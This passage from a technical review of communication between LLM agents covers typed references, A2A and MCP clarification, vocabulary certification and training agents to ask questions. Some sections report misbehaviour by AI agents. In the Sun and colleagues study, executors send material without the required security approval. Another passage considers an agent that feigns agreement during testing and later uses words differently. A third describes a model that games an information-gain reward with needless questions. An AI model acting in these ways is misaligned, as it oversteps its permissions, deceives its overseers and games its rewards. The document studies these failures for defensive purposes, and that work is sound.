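Values also need the details that fix what they mean. A number needs a unit, a time needs a time zone, and a document needs a version, since the text of doc_318 may change while its ID stays the same. A category can have a version too. "Large customer, definition 3" points to one written rule, though both agents still have to apply it the same way, which certified vocabularies are meant to ensure. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent protocols, similarly recommends that data types cover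 units, identifiers and time zones so that software can check "meaning, not just shape".

The sender can also list the candidates it considered. The list shows whether it chose between two people or found only one, but this is informative only if the message also records whether the search was complete. If the sender could not choose, it needs a way to record that, such as a status of "unresolved". The recipient field might then look like this:

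```json
"recipient": {
  "status": "resolved",
  "id": "person_27",
  "description": "Alex Moreno, legal",
  "candidates": ["person_27", "person_31"],
  "search_complete": true,
  "source": "manager's message, 14:20"
}
```

A precondition is a statement that must be true before an action goes ahead, such as "the recipient works in legal" or "doc_318 is still at version 2". The receiver's software checks it just before acting and stops if it is false. If the orchestrator entered person_31 by mistake, the first condition would fail, because person_31 is Alex Chen, who works for another company.

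Checking an identifier against a condition works only if the two come from different sources. An orchestrator that remembers the manager's remark about legal can catch its own mistake in the number. If it looked up the wrong Alex and copied "partner company" from his record, the identifier and the condition would agree, but both would be wrong. Similarly, a unit label copied from a specification won't reveal that the value is actually in a different unit.

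The last addition is a read-back, in which the receiver looks up each identifier and tells the sender what it found before acting: "I will email the customer announcement, draft 2, to Alex Chen at the partner company." The orchestrator can compare this with its history and stop the email if the two don't match. The receiver has to describe the record rather than repeat the identifier. Identifiers are seldom garbled in transit, so "I will email person_31" would just return the sender's own mistake.

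A read-back requires an extra message and a sender that is still running, so it makes most sense before actions that are hard to undo. It also tests only whether the receiver agrees with the sender, so GPT-5 would have approved a read-back about the song.

### Required fields and invented values

Requiring a model to fill in a recipient's number may lead it to invent one. Models already add details they don't have, as GPT-5 did with recent books' authors. A strict validator can make this worse because it rejects a blank field but accepts a plausible invented number.

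To fix this, the schema can require the field but accept either an identifier with a source or the status "unresolved" with a reason. A sender that doesn't know the identifier can then say so and still pass validation, and the receiver's software can block only the actions that depend on the missing value. In the example, the subagent could change the launch date while the recipient was unresolved, but it could not send the email.

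Asking for a source also makes made-up values easier to catch. A model can invent a source as easily as a number, but software can check whether the manager sent a message at 14:20.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) tested a scheme of this kind. A model decided whether the request settled each field's value, left it ambiguous or didn't mention it, and then sent one question about each unsettled field. In some tests, the request was to book a flight, and the traveller had not chosen among eight airlines. Claude Sonnet filled in every field correctly in 72% of these cases, and in 0% when it had to answer in one call without asking. For Gemma, a weaker model, the figures were 88% and 16%.

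These results are encouraging but do not settle the objection. A program that knew the right answer replied to every question, so the gain combines the benefit of marking a field as unsettled with the benefit of getting the answer. The models scored 67% and 75% when they could ask questions in ordinary language, which accounts for most of the improvement. When guessing, they scored only 23% and 29% even on requests with no ambiguity, so something besides the missing airline was lowering their scores. The experiment also did not compare required fields with optional ones, as a direct test would.

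The same work gives better evidence for listing candidates. On ambiguous factual questions, Claude Sonnet answered 51% correctly when it had a list of possible values and 35% when it followed the same procedure without one, barely more than the 33% it got by guessing. It asked for clarification on every question when it had no list, but only on the ambiguous ones when it had one. The list itself probably revealed which questions were ambiguous, since the model separated them perfectly, but a complete list of candidates would also show a subagent that there are two people called Alex.

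In the flight bookings, removing the list made no difference. A model can tell that a traveller hasn't mentioned an airline without knowing which airlines exist, but it has to know who is in the address book to tell that "Alex" is ambiguous.

### From FIPA-ACL to A2A and MCP

Agents used typed messages long before they ran on language models. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with KQML, a language from the early 1990s that labeled each message with its purpose, such as "ask" or "tell". Its successor, FIPA-ACL, from a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, gave each message separate fields for the sender, the receiver and the content.

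FIPA-ACL also had an "ontology" field, in which the sender could name the vocabulary it was using. Here, an ontology is a formal description of the concepts in some area and how they relate. Fleming and colleagues argue that the field only labeled the vocabulary, which helped if both agents already had it but gave them no way to reconcile two different ones. Even a shared ontology would not have resolved the ambiguity in the launch brief, because it could define what a launch document is but not identify which of two launch documents the orchestrator meant.

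Today's protocols mostly replace formal ontologies with lighter messages in JSON, a common text format for structured data. They include MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. Google released A2A in April 2025 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both protocols since August.

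An A2A message can contain text, raw data, a web address or structured data, so the orchestrator could send either the five-field form or the original sentence about Alex, and both would be valid. A2A also treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the sender has no access to its tools, memory or plans. The sender can learn which Alex the receiver found only if the receiver reports it.

### How an agent signals that it needs an answer

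In A2A, each piece of delegated work is a task with a state, such as "working" or "completed". An agent that needs more information pauses the task by setting its state to "input required", and the sender can reply under the same task number. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a technical reference, describes this state as a need for "additional user input", but in Ghumare's sample code the delegating agent writes its messages in the role of the user, so a question would reach that agent first.

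The four responses to an ambiguous reference fit these states unevenly:

| Receiver's response | State of the A2A task |
|---|---|
| Asks for clarification | Input required |
| Refuses | Rejected |
| Acts on a stated assumption | Completed |
| Guesses | Completed |

A developer who monitors only the task states can't distinguish a stated assumption from a guess, because the difference is in the text of the result. By then the sender has to start a new task to make a correction, because "completed" is final and any further message to the old task returns an error.

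The receiver could state its assumption earlier, in a status update while it works. But by default, the sender's call doesn't return until the task finishes or pauses, so the sender sees the update in time only if it chose to follow the task's progress. Pausing with "input required" is safer when the next step is sending an email.

In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced elicitation, a feature that lets a tool's server ask the user questions. Since the July 2026 revision, the server has sent its question in an "input_required" result. The protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* says the server should ask again, instead of returning an error, if the reply leaves out something the server needs.

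The question can be a short typed form. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list. Each choice can pair a title, such as "Alex Moreno, legal", with a value, such as person_27, so that the user picks a person and the server receives an identifier. The server also has to handle users who decline or close the form without choosing.

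A field in these forms can have a default value, which software that supports defaults should fill in before the user opens the form. If an address book set the default to its first match, a busy user could approve that guess with one click, and the log would record it as the user's decision, so a field for choosing between people should start empty.

A server can use elicitation only if the agent's software supports it. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal behind the July revision, reported that adoption of elicitation and similar features was very low or blocked for many remote servers because the old design was complex to operate. That design required servers to keep connections open and remember unfinished calls. The revision removes both requirements for simple tools. Elicitation also sends the question to the user, but in a handoff the answer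 may be in the orchestrator's history.

### Standard form, private meaning

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols and concluded that most standardise how messages are sent and structured, but leave agents to work out whether they understand the messages the same way. Their example is "Book a flight to Springfield." A protocol can deliver the request and confirm that the destination is text, but a human travel agent would ask which Springfield. Developers who want a software agent to ask such questions have to build that into their prompts or code, and each does so differently.

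The comparison is a little harsh on MCP, which it marks as having no support for clarification even though elicitation lets a server ask questions. This doesn't undermine the main argument, because the server must still detect that something needs clarifying before it can ask.

Fleming and colleagues propose a new layer to fill the gap. Two agents would agree on a named and versioned set of definitions, such as version 2.1 of a travel vocabulary, before exchanging requests. If a request to fly to New York left the airport code unclear, the layer would send a formal question about that field. Sander and colleagues found that two of the nine protocols they examined let agents negotiate the format itself by agreeing on a schema while they are running.

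Typed messages and schemas help when two agents have different vocabularies. They help less with a reference such as "the launch document", because the agents could agree on the definition of a document and still open different files. A general protocol can't list every company's documents and staff, so it has to leave the agents to work out some of the meaning. It can provide a place for the identifier, a record of the alternatives and a standard way to ask which one is meant.

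### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

A handoff can also fail even when every reference in it is correct. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied what happens to conditions that forbid an action until someone resolves them. In one example, an agent has to send a redacted summary to an outside company before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it. A reviewing agent notices the problem. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the work. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but sends the summary anyway.

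The researchers describe a blocking condition with four fields: a stop status, the missing prerequisite, the person or team who can supply it, and a safe fallback. In the example, the summary must not go out until the security team gives approval, and the fallback is to request that approval.

The experiment covered 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, a reviewer with access to the full policy correctly identified the condition. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate executor chose an action without access to the policy. When the handoff stated the condition directly, the condition was preserved every time and no executor took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval to be settled later, executors took the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs.

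Repeated summarising weakened or removed the condition in 97.2% of handoffs and led to forbidden actions in 31.9% of runs. With a form of summarising that preserved the schema, these figures were 27.8% and 0%.

To find out which fields mattered, Sun and colleagues added fields back to 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each handoff through two executor setups, giving 128 runs for each row of the table.

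| Fields added to the handoff | Executor recognised the condition | Executor took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except who can supply it | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status, a statement that the missing approval blocked the action, had the largest effect. In a separate comparison with newly written handoffs, adding it alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%. Adding only the prerequisite, a statement that approval was missing, reduced them to 73.4%.

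The setup favours this result because the executors were instructed to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as optional, and some repairs also changed the action that the handoff recommended. The experiment shows that a stop status works when the receiver is instructed to obey it. An agent without such instructions might be less careful. The tasks were also artificial, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions.

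The reviewer and the executor refer to the same summary and the same approval, but they disagree about whether the file can be sent without that approval. A read-back would not expose this disagreement, because the executor could name the right approval and still send the file. In the launch example, the orchestrator could identify Alex Moreno by number and still change "must approve the announcement" to "usually likes to see announcements". The form needs one field to identify Alex and another to state whether the work has to wait for him.

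The two failures can overlap. In one of the handoffs, compression removed the fact that an approval for one support ticket did not extend to a copy of that ticket, and the next agent treated the approval as covering both. "The approval" now referred to something wider than the reviewer meant, so the handoff had changed the referent as well as the force.

The researchers also kept the damaged handoffs and changed how the executor handled them. Prompting the executor to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and giving it the result of a permission lookup reduced them to 0%. Either change would protect the email in the launch example, but the next agent to read the handoff would still see the approval described as optional.

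## Checking that two agents mean the same by a word

An identifier such as person_27 settles which person "Alex" refers to because the name stands for one person, but it can't do the same for a word like "high-risk", which covers many cases, including some that nobody has seen yet.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy agent that tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the policy agent counts any concern as high-risk and the execution agent counts only severe ones, the execution agent will miss cases the policy agent wanted flagged, and neither will notice. The paper proposes testing such words before agents rely on them.

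People also mean different things by the same words. Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, recounts that in 1951 a CIA office reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%, but his colleagues gave figures from 20% to 80%. Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, argued for using a few key expressions consistently. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people interpret five expressions of probability, including "likely" and "very unlikely", similarly enough to form the basis of standard scales in medicine and intelligence.

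Language models also apply the same term differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) found systematic differences in what models count as hate speech. When a sentence praised a group but used a slur for it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the sentence as harmful, while some other systems seemed to judge it by its positive sentiment (Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*). The newer models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) usually gave the same label, but Qwen3.5 often considered content safe when Gemma 4 labelled it rude.

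### Testing a term on shared cases

The test by Schoenegger and colleagues uses a set of events, which can be any inputs both agents can observe, such as transactions or images. For each event, each agent says whether the term applies or gives a neutral answer. A public ledger records every answer so that a third party can check the result later.

Suppose an orchestrator and a subagent judge whether five payments are high-risk. The answers here are invented.

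| Payment | Orchestrator | Subagent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to a new supplier abroad | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| $9,000 to a new local supplier | Yes | No | Contradiction |
| $12,000 refund to a customer | Yes | Neutral | No comparison |
| $200 monthly subscription | No | No | Agreement |
| Payment with no details | Neutral | Neutral | Ignored |

Both agents gave a definite answer on only three payments, so only those three allow a comparison. The agents contradict each other on one of them. Coverage is the number of comparisons divided by the number of events on which at least one agent gave a definite answer, which is 3/4 here.

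A term passes if its coverage is high enough and the agents' true contradiction rate is probably below a chosen threshold. The terms that pass form a "certified core", and agents use only these terms for decisions they must agree on. They can still use other words for exploration and low-stakes messages. If "high-risk" failed, the orchestrator would have to rephrase its instruction in certified terms or, presumably, list the payments itself.

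### How many comparisons a term needs

Two agents might agree on ten payments by luck, so the test estimates how high the true contradiction rate could plausibly be. Let *k* be the number of comparisons, *c* the number of contradictions, and *p̂* = *c*/*k* the observed rate. The Wilson upper bound is

*u* = [*p̂* + *z*²/(2*k*) + *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*k* + *z*²/(4*k*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

where *z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. The term passes if *u* is no higher than the threshold, *τ*.

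With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to *u* = *z*²/(*k* + *z*²), or about 2.706/(*k* + 2.706). This is 5.04% after 51 comparisons and 4.95% after 52, so a term needs 52 comparisons without a contradiction to pass at a 5% threshold, and each contradiction raises that number.

| Contradictions | Comparisons needed at a 5% threshold | Highest observed rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 0% |
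| 1 | 87 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 118 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 202 | 2.5% |

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of about 2% to 5% for safety-critical work and 10% to 20% for exploratory work. A term with no contradictions needs 133 comparisons to meet a 2% threshold, but only 25 to meet a 10% threshold.

*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson method for small samples, but the method is approximate. Two agents that contradict each other 5% of the time will still get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction in 6.9% of tests, slightly more than the 5% that a 95% confidence level allows. An exact calculation puts the required number of comparisons at 59.

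The theorem in the paper is also too strong. According to the theorem, if a term passes, its true contradiction rate is below the threshold with at least 95% probability. But a confidence bound only limits how often a term passes when its rate is above the threshold. If a developer tested 100 terms with 52 comparisons each, and all had true rates just above 5%, about seven would pass, and all seven would be above the threshold.

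### How a poor match can pass

Rare categories cause a more practical problem. Suppose two agents judge 200 payments, and the orchestrator considers two of them high-risk while the subagent considers none high-risk. Two contradictions in 200 comparisons give an upper bound of 3% on the contradiction rate, so the term passes at a 5% threshold even though the subagent flagged none of the payments.

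Statisticians know this problem from studies of human raters. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that if all of two raters' agreement is about one category, they can agree on nearly everything and still have a kappa below zero, which means they agree less than chance would predict. In the payments example, kappa is zero. A developer could avoid this problem by including many more payments that at least one agent considers high-risk and calculating a separate contradiction rate for those, which is 100% in the example.

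Neutral answers can also hide a difference in meaning. Suppose the orchestrator calls 520 payments high-risk, and the subagent agrees about 52 but is neutral about the other 468. There are no contradictions, and coverage is 10%, the minimum Schoenegger and colleagues used in their simulations. The term would pass the check, although the subagent might flag only a tenth of the payments the orchestrator wanted flagged. A much higher coverage requirement would prevent this.

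### Simulations and a test on two small models

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. They tested the words on 400 events and measured disagreement on 600 others, with a threshold of 5% and a confidence level of 95%. They made 5% of answers neutral at random and reversed 1% of the rest.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Terms certified, of six |
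|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the random noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Each agent's answers flip 1% of the time, so noise alone would produce roughly the disagreement that remains, about 2%. The test therefore removed nearly all the disagreement that came from different meanings.

It did this by removing words. When the agents' meanings differed greatly, no word passed in 95 of 100 runs, so the 1.8% comes from the other five. An empty vocabulary is a useful warning that the agents shouldn't coordinate in these words, but it doesn't help them complete the task.

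The test also rejected more than a third of the terms when the agents' meanings were identical. Small samples probably explain this. A term with a true contradiction rate of 2% has only a 35% chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction. With 400 comparisons, its chance of passing would be about 94%.

The researchers then tried the method on language models. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 150 examples each, with different labels so that the versions would disagree. They tested six terms: "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". After 120 test scenarios with a threshold of 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new scenarios, disagreement was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with only those two.

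This result establishes very little. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so a rate of 2.6% represents one or two contradictions. With two in 77, for example, the researchers' own formula would give an upper bound of 7.5%, above their threshold. The difference between 5.3% and 2.6% could easily be due to chance.

The word "sensitive" also passed narrowly. Its 2% contradiction rate implies two contradictions. A third would have excluded it at 95% confidence, even if all 120 scenarios had allowed a comparison. Neither model passed work to the other, so the experiment shows that the procedure can run on language models but not that it makes handoffs more reliable.

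### When meanings drift

A certificate describes two agents at the time of the test, and a model update can change how either one uses a word. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) points out that a new version can score higher overall and still fail on cases the old version got right. Developers may not hear about every change. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, which suggests an unannounced change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found undocumented changes in what models refuse or flag.

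Schoenegger and colleagues propose recertification, which repeats the test at intervals on fresh events and removes any term that no longer passes. In a simulation, they changed one agent's use of a term partway through. Without recertification, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. This average was still below the 5% threshold, but if the agents used the terms equally often, the rate for the changed term would have been about 13%, so developers need to check each term separately. Recertification brought disagreement back to about 2% and reduced the average number of certified terms from 4.4 to 3.5.

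A new model version is an obvious time to repeat the test. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for a related kind of monitoring, which compares an agent's reasoning with an approved baseline. When the model changes, the agent stops work until it has passed validation again and has a new baseline. Testing only when the model changes would miss some changes in meaning, because the gradual adaptation that Reid and colleagues describe can also change agents' vocabulary, with no error or decision to mark its start. Agents can also end up with different versions of their reference material. In one system that *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) examined, nothing ensured that two agents used the same version of their definitions.

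Recertification compares the agents only with each other. If both run on the same model and an update changes them in the same way, they will still agree, but "high-risk" may now cover different payments than it did last month. *RADE* (2026) suggests a measure that would help, the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. For a term, this would be the share of saved events on which an agent's answer has changed. A change may be an improvement, so someone has to review the cases where the answer changed.

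Renegotiation can restore a term that has failed the test. The agent that has given more definite answers about the term becomes the reference, the other adopts its interpretation, and both take the test again on new events. In the simulation, this raised the number of certified terms from 3.5 to 4.0. Schoenegger and colleagues call the mechanism a sketch. Its rule for choosing the reference is weak, because an agent that is never neutral would usually be chosen, whether or not it was right. If the term comes from a company's policy, asking whoever wrote the policy makes more sense.

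### What agreement leaves open

Schoenegger and colleagues base their method on the work of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that this kind of evidence can't settle what a word refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his best-known example. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, who agrees to the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present. The word might mean a rabbit or an undetached part of a rabbit, since one is always present when the other is.

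The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that the speaker's expression for "is the same as" might really mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" would fit both "rabbit" and "rabbit part" as translations. Philosophers still disagree about this reply. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed versions of the objection that such questions can settle the translation, while Christopher Hookway argued that Quine could always find another translation that fits. Quine accepted that people translate well enough in practice.

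The protocol is meant only to ensure that agents respond alike, so Quine's argument doesn't refute it. Two agents that differed only over whether a word meant rabbits or rabbit parts would probably flag the same cases. A more ordinary version of the problem matters more. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) mentions a computer vision system whose label "wolf" referred to snow. A system that recognised wolves would agree with it about photos of wolves in snow but not about photos of wolves on grass.

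Unlike Quine's problem, this one can be solved by including a photo of a wolf on grass. Similarly, if one agent treats payments over $10,000 as high-risk and the other treats foreign payments as high-risk, they will agree on any sample where all the large payments are foreign and all the small ones are domestic. To reveal the difference, the sample needs some large domestic payments and some small foreign ones. The statistical bound applies only to future cases that resemble the sample.

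Agents that pass the test on individual words may still disagree about combinations of them. Schoenegger and colleagues note that agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk", so a developer should test the whole phrase. Errors can also accumulate across terms. If a decision depends on five certified terms, each with a contradiction rate of 5%, the agents could disagree about at least one of them in up to 25% of cases.

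Context also makes this harder, because "sensitive" can mean different things in medicine and politics. Testing the word on events from both fields would reveal whether the agents differ. But in a handoff, the context also includes the sender's conversation. If the manager has explained to the orchestrator which customers count as large, the orchestrator may now use "large" differently from when it took the test, while a new subagent that hasn't seen the conversation won't.

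The agents may also agree with each other but not with the person they work for. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified problems in school maths tutoring conversations. They agreed with each other at kappa values of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human consensus on the same 100 items at only 0.52 to 0.60. The models seemed to make the same errors. Having a person judge some of the test events would help reveal such errors.

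The procedure depends on agents answering as they would when working. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pretend to agree and later use the word differently, but they consider the planning this requires "likely beyond current architectures". Agents now routinely carry out long tasks with many steps, so that assumption is a weak safeguard. They suggest adding tests that are hidden or run at unpredictable times. Even an honest agent may act differently from how it answers a direct question, as many models did in Su and Cardie's experiments with ambiguous questions. It would be safer to insert test cases into ordinary work and record which ones the agent flags.

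Two agents can pass the test perfectly and still pick out different records. If they agree about which files are reports, the word "report" passes, but they may still take "the report" to refer to different files.

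## Training agents to ask before they act

When a shared vocabulary can't settle which file or person a message refers to, someone has to ask. Prompting agents to ask is unreliable, because many then ask about everything or keep guessing. Several groups have therefore tried training them to ask. Lin and colleagues trained a model specifically for messages between agents, while the other methods described here involve a person and an agent.

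### When, whom and what to ask

An agent has to learn when to ask instead of acting, whom to ask, and what to ask. In the launch example, the subagent should ask about "Alex" only if it can't tell from its tools and instructions whether the name refers to Alex Moreno or Alex Chen. It should ask the orchestrator, which has the manager's conversation. It should ask "Which team is Alex in?", which would identify the right person, rather than "Can you give me more context?", which might only get the same brief back.

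Most of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well.

The simplest reward, 1 if the task ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't, can teach a model to guess even when asking would score higher. A guess between two equally likely people scores 0.5 on average and a question with a reliable answer scores 1, but a model that rarely asks has few chances to learn this. If it asks in 2% of attempts and training compares five attempts at each task, about 90% of those comparisons contain no question, and training on them rewards lucky guesses over unlucky ones.

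Rewarding questions directly has the opposite problem, because a model rewarded for every question can increase its reward by asking about everything. Rewarding only informative questions doesn't entirely prevent this. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the information it drew out of a simulated user. The model learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the simulated user would answer with the next part of its instructions. The researchers had to train with a stricter simulated user that revealed nothing when asked vague questions.

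### A clarifier at each handoff

Lin and colleagues' clarifier, AgentAsk, reviews each message between two agents. It receives the message, the user's request or the current subtask, the identities of the sender and receiver, and the two agents' recent exchanges. It then either passes the message on unchanged or asks one of the agents a short question. The reply goes to the receiver along with the message, and AgentAsk can ask again if something is still unclear.

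AgentAsk is instructed to ask the sender most questions about references. It can ask the receiver instead if later steps require the receiver to commit to one reading. It is also instructed not to ask when the nearby context settles the reference.

In the Easter egg problem, the first agent subtracted 20 from the wrong person's total. AgentAsk asked that agent whether "20 less" applied to Tank's own rounds. The agent then corrected its equations and answer.

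AgentAsk could write that question, which nearly states the correction, because it had the full word problem to compare with the message. A clarifier between an orchestrator and its subagent might have only the brief, "Update the launch document and send it to Alex", and couldn't tell from it which Alex the orchestrator chose.

### How AgentAsk learns

Training begins with imitation. A stronger model goes through logs of earlier runs and labels each handoff with one of the four error types or "none". When it would ask a question, it also supplies the addressee and the wording. AgentAsk learns to reproduce these choices by minimising

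*L* = *L*<sub>type</sub> + *λL*<sub>ask</sub>

where *L*<sub>type</sub> measures its mistakes about the label, *L*<sub>ask</sub> measures its mistakes about the addressee and the wording, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The second term counts only when the stronger model asked something.

Imitation alone raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in the three multi-agent systems for which Lin and colleagues give detailed results. The imitated examples show which questions a stronger model would ask, but not whether the answers improved the work or were worth the delay.

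Reinforcement learning then adds three rewards at each handoff. The effectiveness reward is 1 if AgentAsk asks a question and no further clarification is needed, −1 if it asks and more is still needed, and 0 if it does not ask. The parsimony reward subtracts a penalty for each recent question after the first. The format reward is a bonus for output in the required form.

Suppose, with invented weights, that effectiveness counts for 1, each recent question after the first subtracts 0.5, and the format bonus is 0.1. A question that settles the matter scores 1.1 if it is the first recent question, but only 0.1 if it is the third. Staying silent scores 0.1 if AgentAsk has asked at most one question recently.

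The effectiveness reward is the same for needless and necessary questions, and for wrong and right answers, provided that AgentAsk doesn't decide to ask again. A further reward for the success of the whole task has to correct for this. Lin and colleagues increase its weight gradually, so that AgentAsk first learns from individual handoffs and later from whether its questions helped produce a correct result.

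They tested the rewards by removing them one at a time. The table shows results on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, in a multi-agent system called MasRouter.

| Rewards used in training | Tasks solved | Added delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 79.0% | – | – |
| All | 83.6% | 3% | 7.7% |
| All except effectiveness | 80.1% | 8% | 7.0% |
| All except parsimony | 81.3% | 18% | 9.6% |
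| All except format | 81.4% | 11% | 9.7% |
| Final success only | 79.7% | 23% | 13.2% |

Training on final success alone gained less than one point and caused the longest delay. This differs from the guessing problem described above, probably because AgentAsk had already learned to ask questions by imitation. The final-success reward did not discourage needless questions. The same version raised costs by 82% on a set of harder mathematics problems.

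### What AgentAsk improved

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems without changing how those systems divided the work. They trained it on one system and then used it in the others. For comparison, they tried GPT-5 as the clarifier. The table gives average scores across two mathematics tests, two programming tests and one general knowledge test.

| System | No clarifier | Gain with AgentAsk | Gain with GPT-5 |
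|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | 78.46% | 3.32 points | 4.58 points |
| AFlow | 79.14% | 3.44 points | 4.65 points |
| MaAS | 80.02% | 3.45 points | 4.69 points |
| MasRouter | 79.61% | 3.29 points | 4.40 points |

AgentAsk therefore achieved about three quarters of GPT-5's gain using Qwen3-4B, a model with only four billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics in MasRouter, it added 8% to the running time and 4.9% to the cost, compared with 29% and 34% for GPT-5. The added cost stayed below 10% on every test with detailed results, but the added time reached 19% on one, despite the paper's claim that both stayed below 10%.

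The gains depended heavily on which model Lin and colleagues trained. When they gave Llama 3.2 3B the same training, average scores rose by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, so gains on one small model may not carry over to another.

The agents doing the tasks ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Some of the benefit may come from a second model catching elementary mistakes, which newer agents probably make less often. The tests were also standard exercises that need no outside context, unlike many briefs to a subagent.

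Referential errors were among the harder ones for AgentAsk to fix. A single question resolved 58.3% of them, compared with 82.5% of data gaps, 75.4% of corrupted values and 49.5% of capability gaps. The sender can often fill a data gap by supplying one value, but a confused symbol may already have affected several equations.

As in the effectiveness reward, "resolved" here means that AgentAsk needed no further clarification. The 58.3% therefore does not measure how often both agents ended up with the same referent.

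### Rewarding a useful reply

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) measure whether a reply helped by checking it against the known answer. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer a person's questions about financial tables and other material. In one example, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward, a tax figure that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", got no new information, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure, 73,260.

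The method uses a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, to estimate the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. The reward for the question is

*r* = 0.3 × [log *P*(right answer, with reply) − log *P*(right answer, without reply)]

with the difference in brackets limited to between −0.5 and 2. A useless reply leaves the probability unchanged and earns nothing.

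CIGAsk teaches the model when to ask by adding a bonus or penalty to its reward. On an ambiguous question, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear question, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly. It also earns up to 1 for its final answer.

Suppose the subagent in the launch example had this training. The probabilities here are invented. Without a reply, the frozen copy assigns a probability of 0.5 to Alex Moreno, the right person. If the orchestrator answers that Alex works in legal, the probability rises to 0.95, which adds 0.3 × log(0.95/0.5), or 0.19, to the reward. If the orchestrator wrongly answers that Alex works at the partner company, the probability drops to 0.05. The difference in log probability then reaches its lower limit, which subtracts 0.15 from the reward.

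| What the subagent does | Final result | Reply | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for Alex's team and gets the right answer | 1 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 1.49 |
| Asks for Alex's team and gets the wrong answer | 0 | −0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Asks for "more context", learns nothing, then guesses | 0.5 on average | 0 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Guesses at once | 0.5 on average | – | −0.3 | 0.20 |

A specific question earns the most if the reply is right, but slightly less than guessing if the reply is wrong, even with the bonus. CIGAsk rescales these rewards before using them, so the totals show the incentives but are not the exact values used in training.

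Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with GPT-4o simulating a user who knew what the question meant. The table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of 1,952 questions about financial reports. The answer score measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
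|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Useful replies only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus for when to ask only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Without the bonus or the reward for useful replies, the model asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions, which supports the argument that rewarding final success teaches models to guess. The bonus had the larger effect on how often the model asked, while the reward for useful replies improved its answers.

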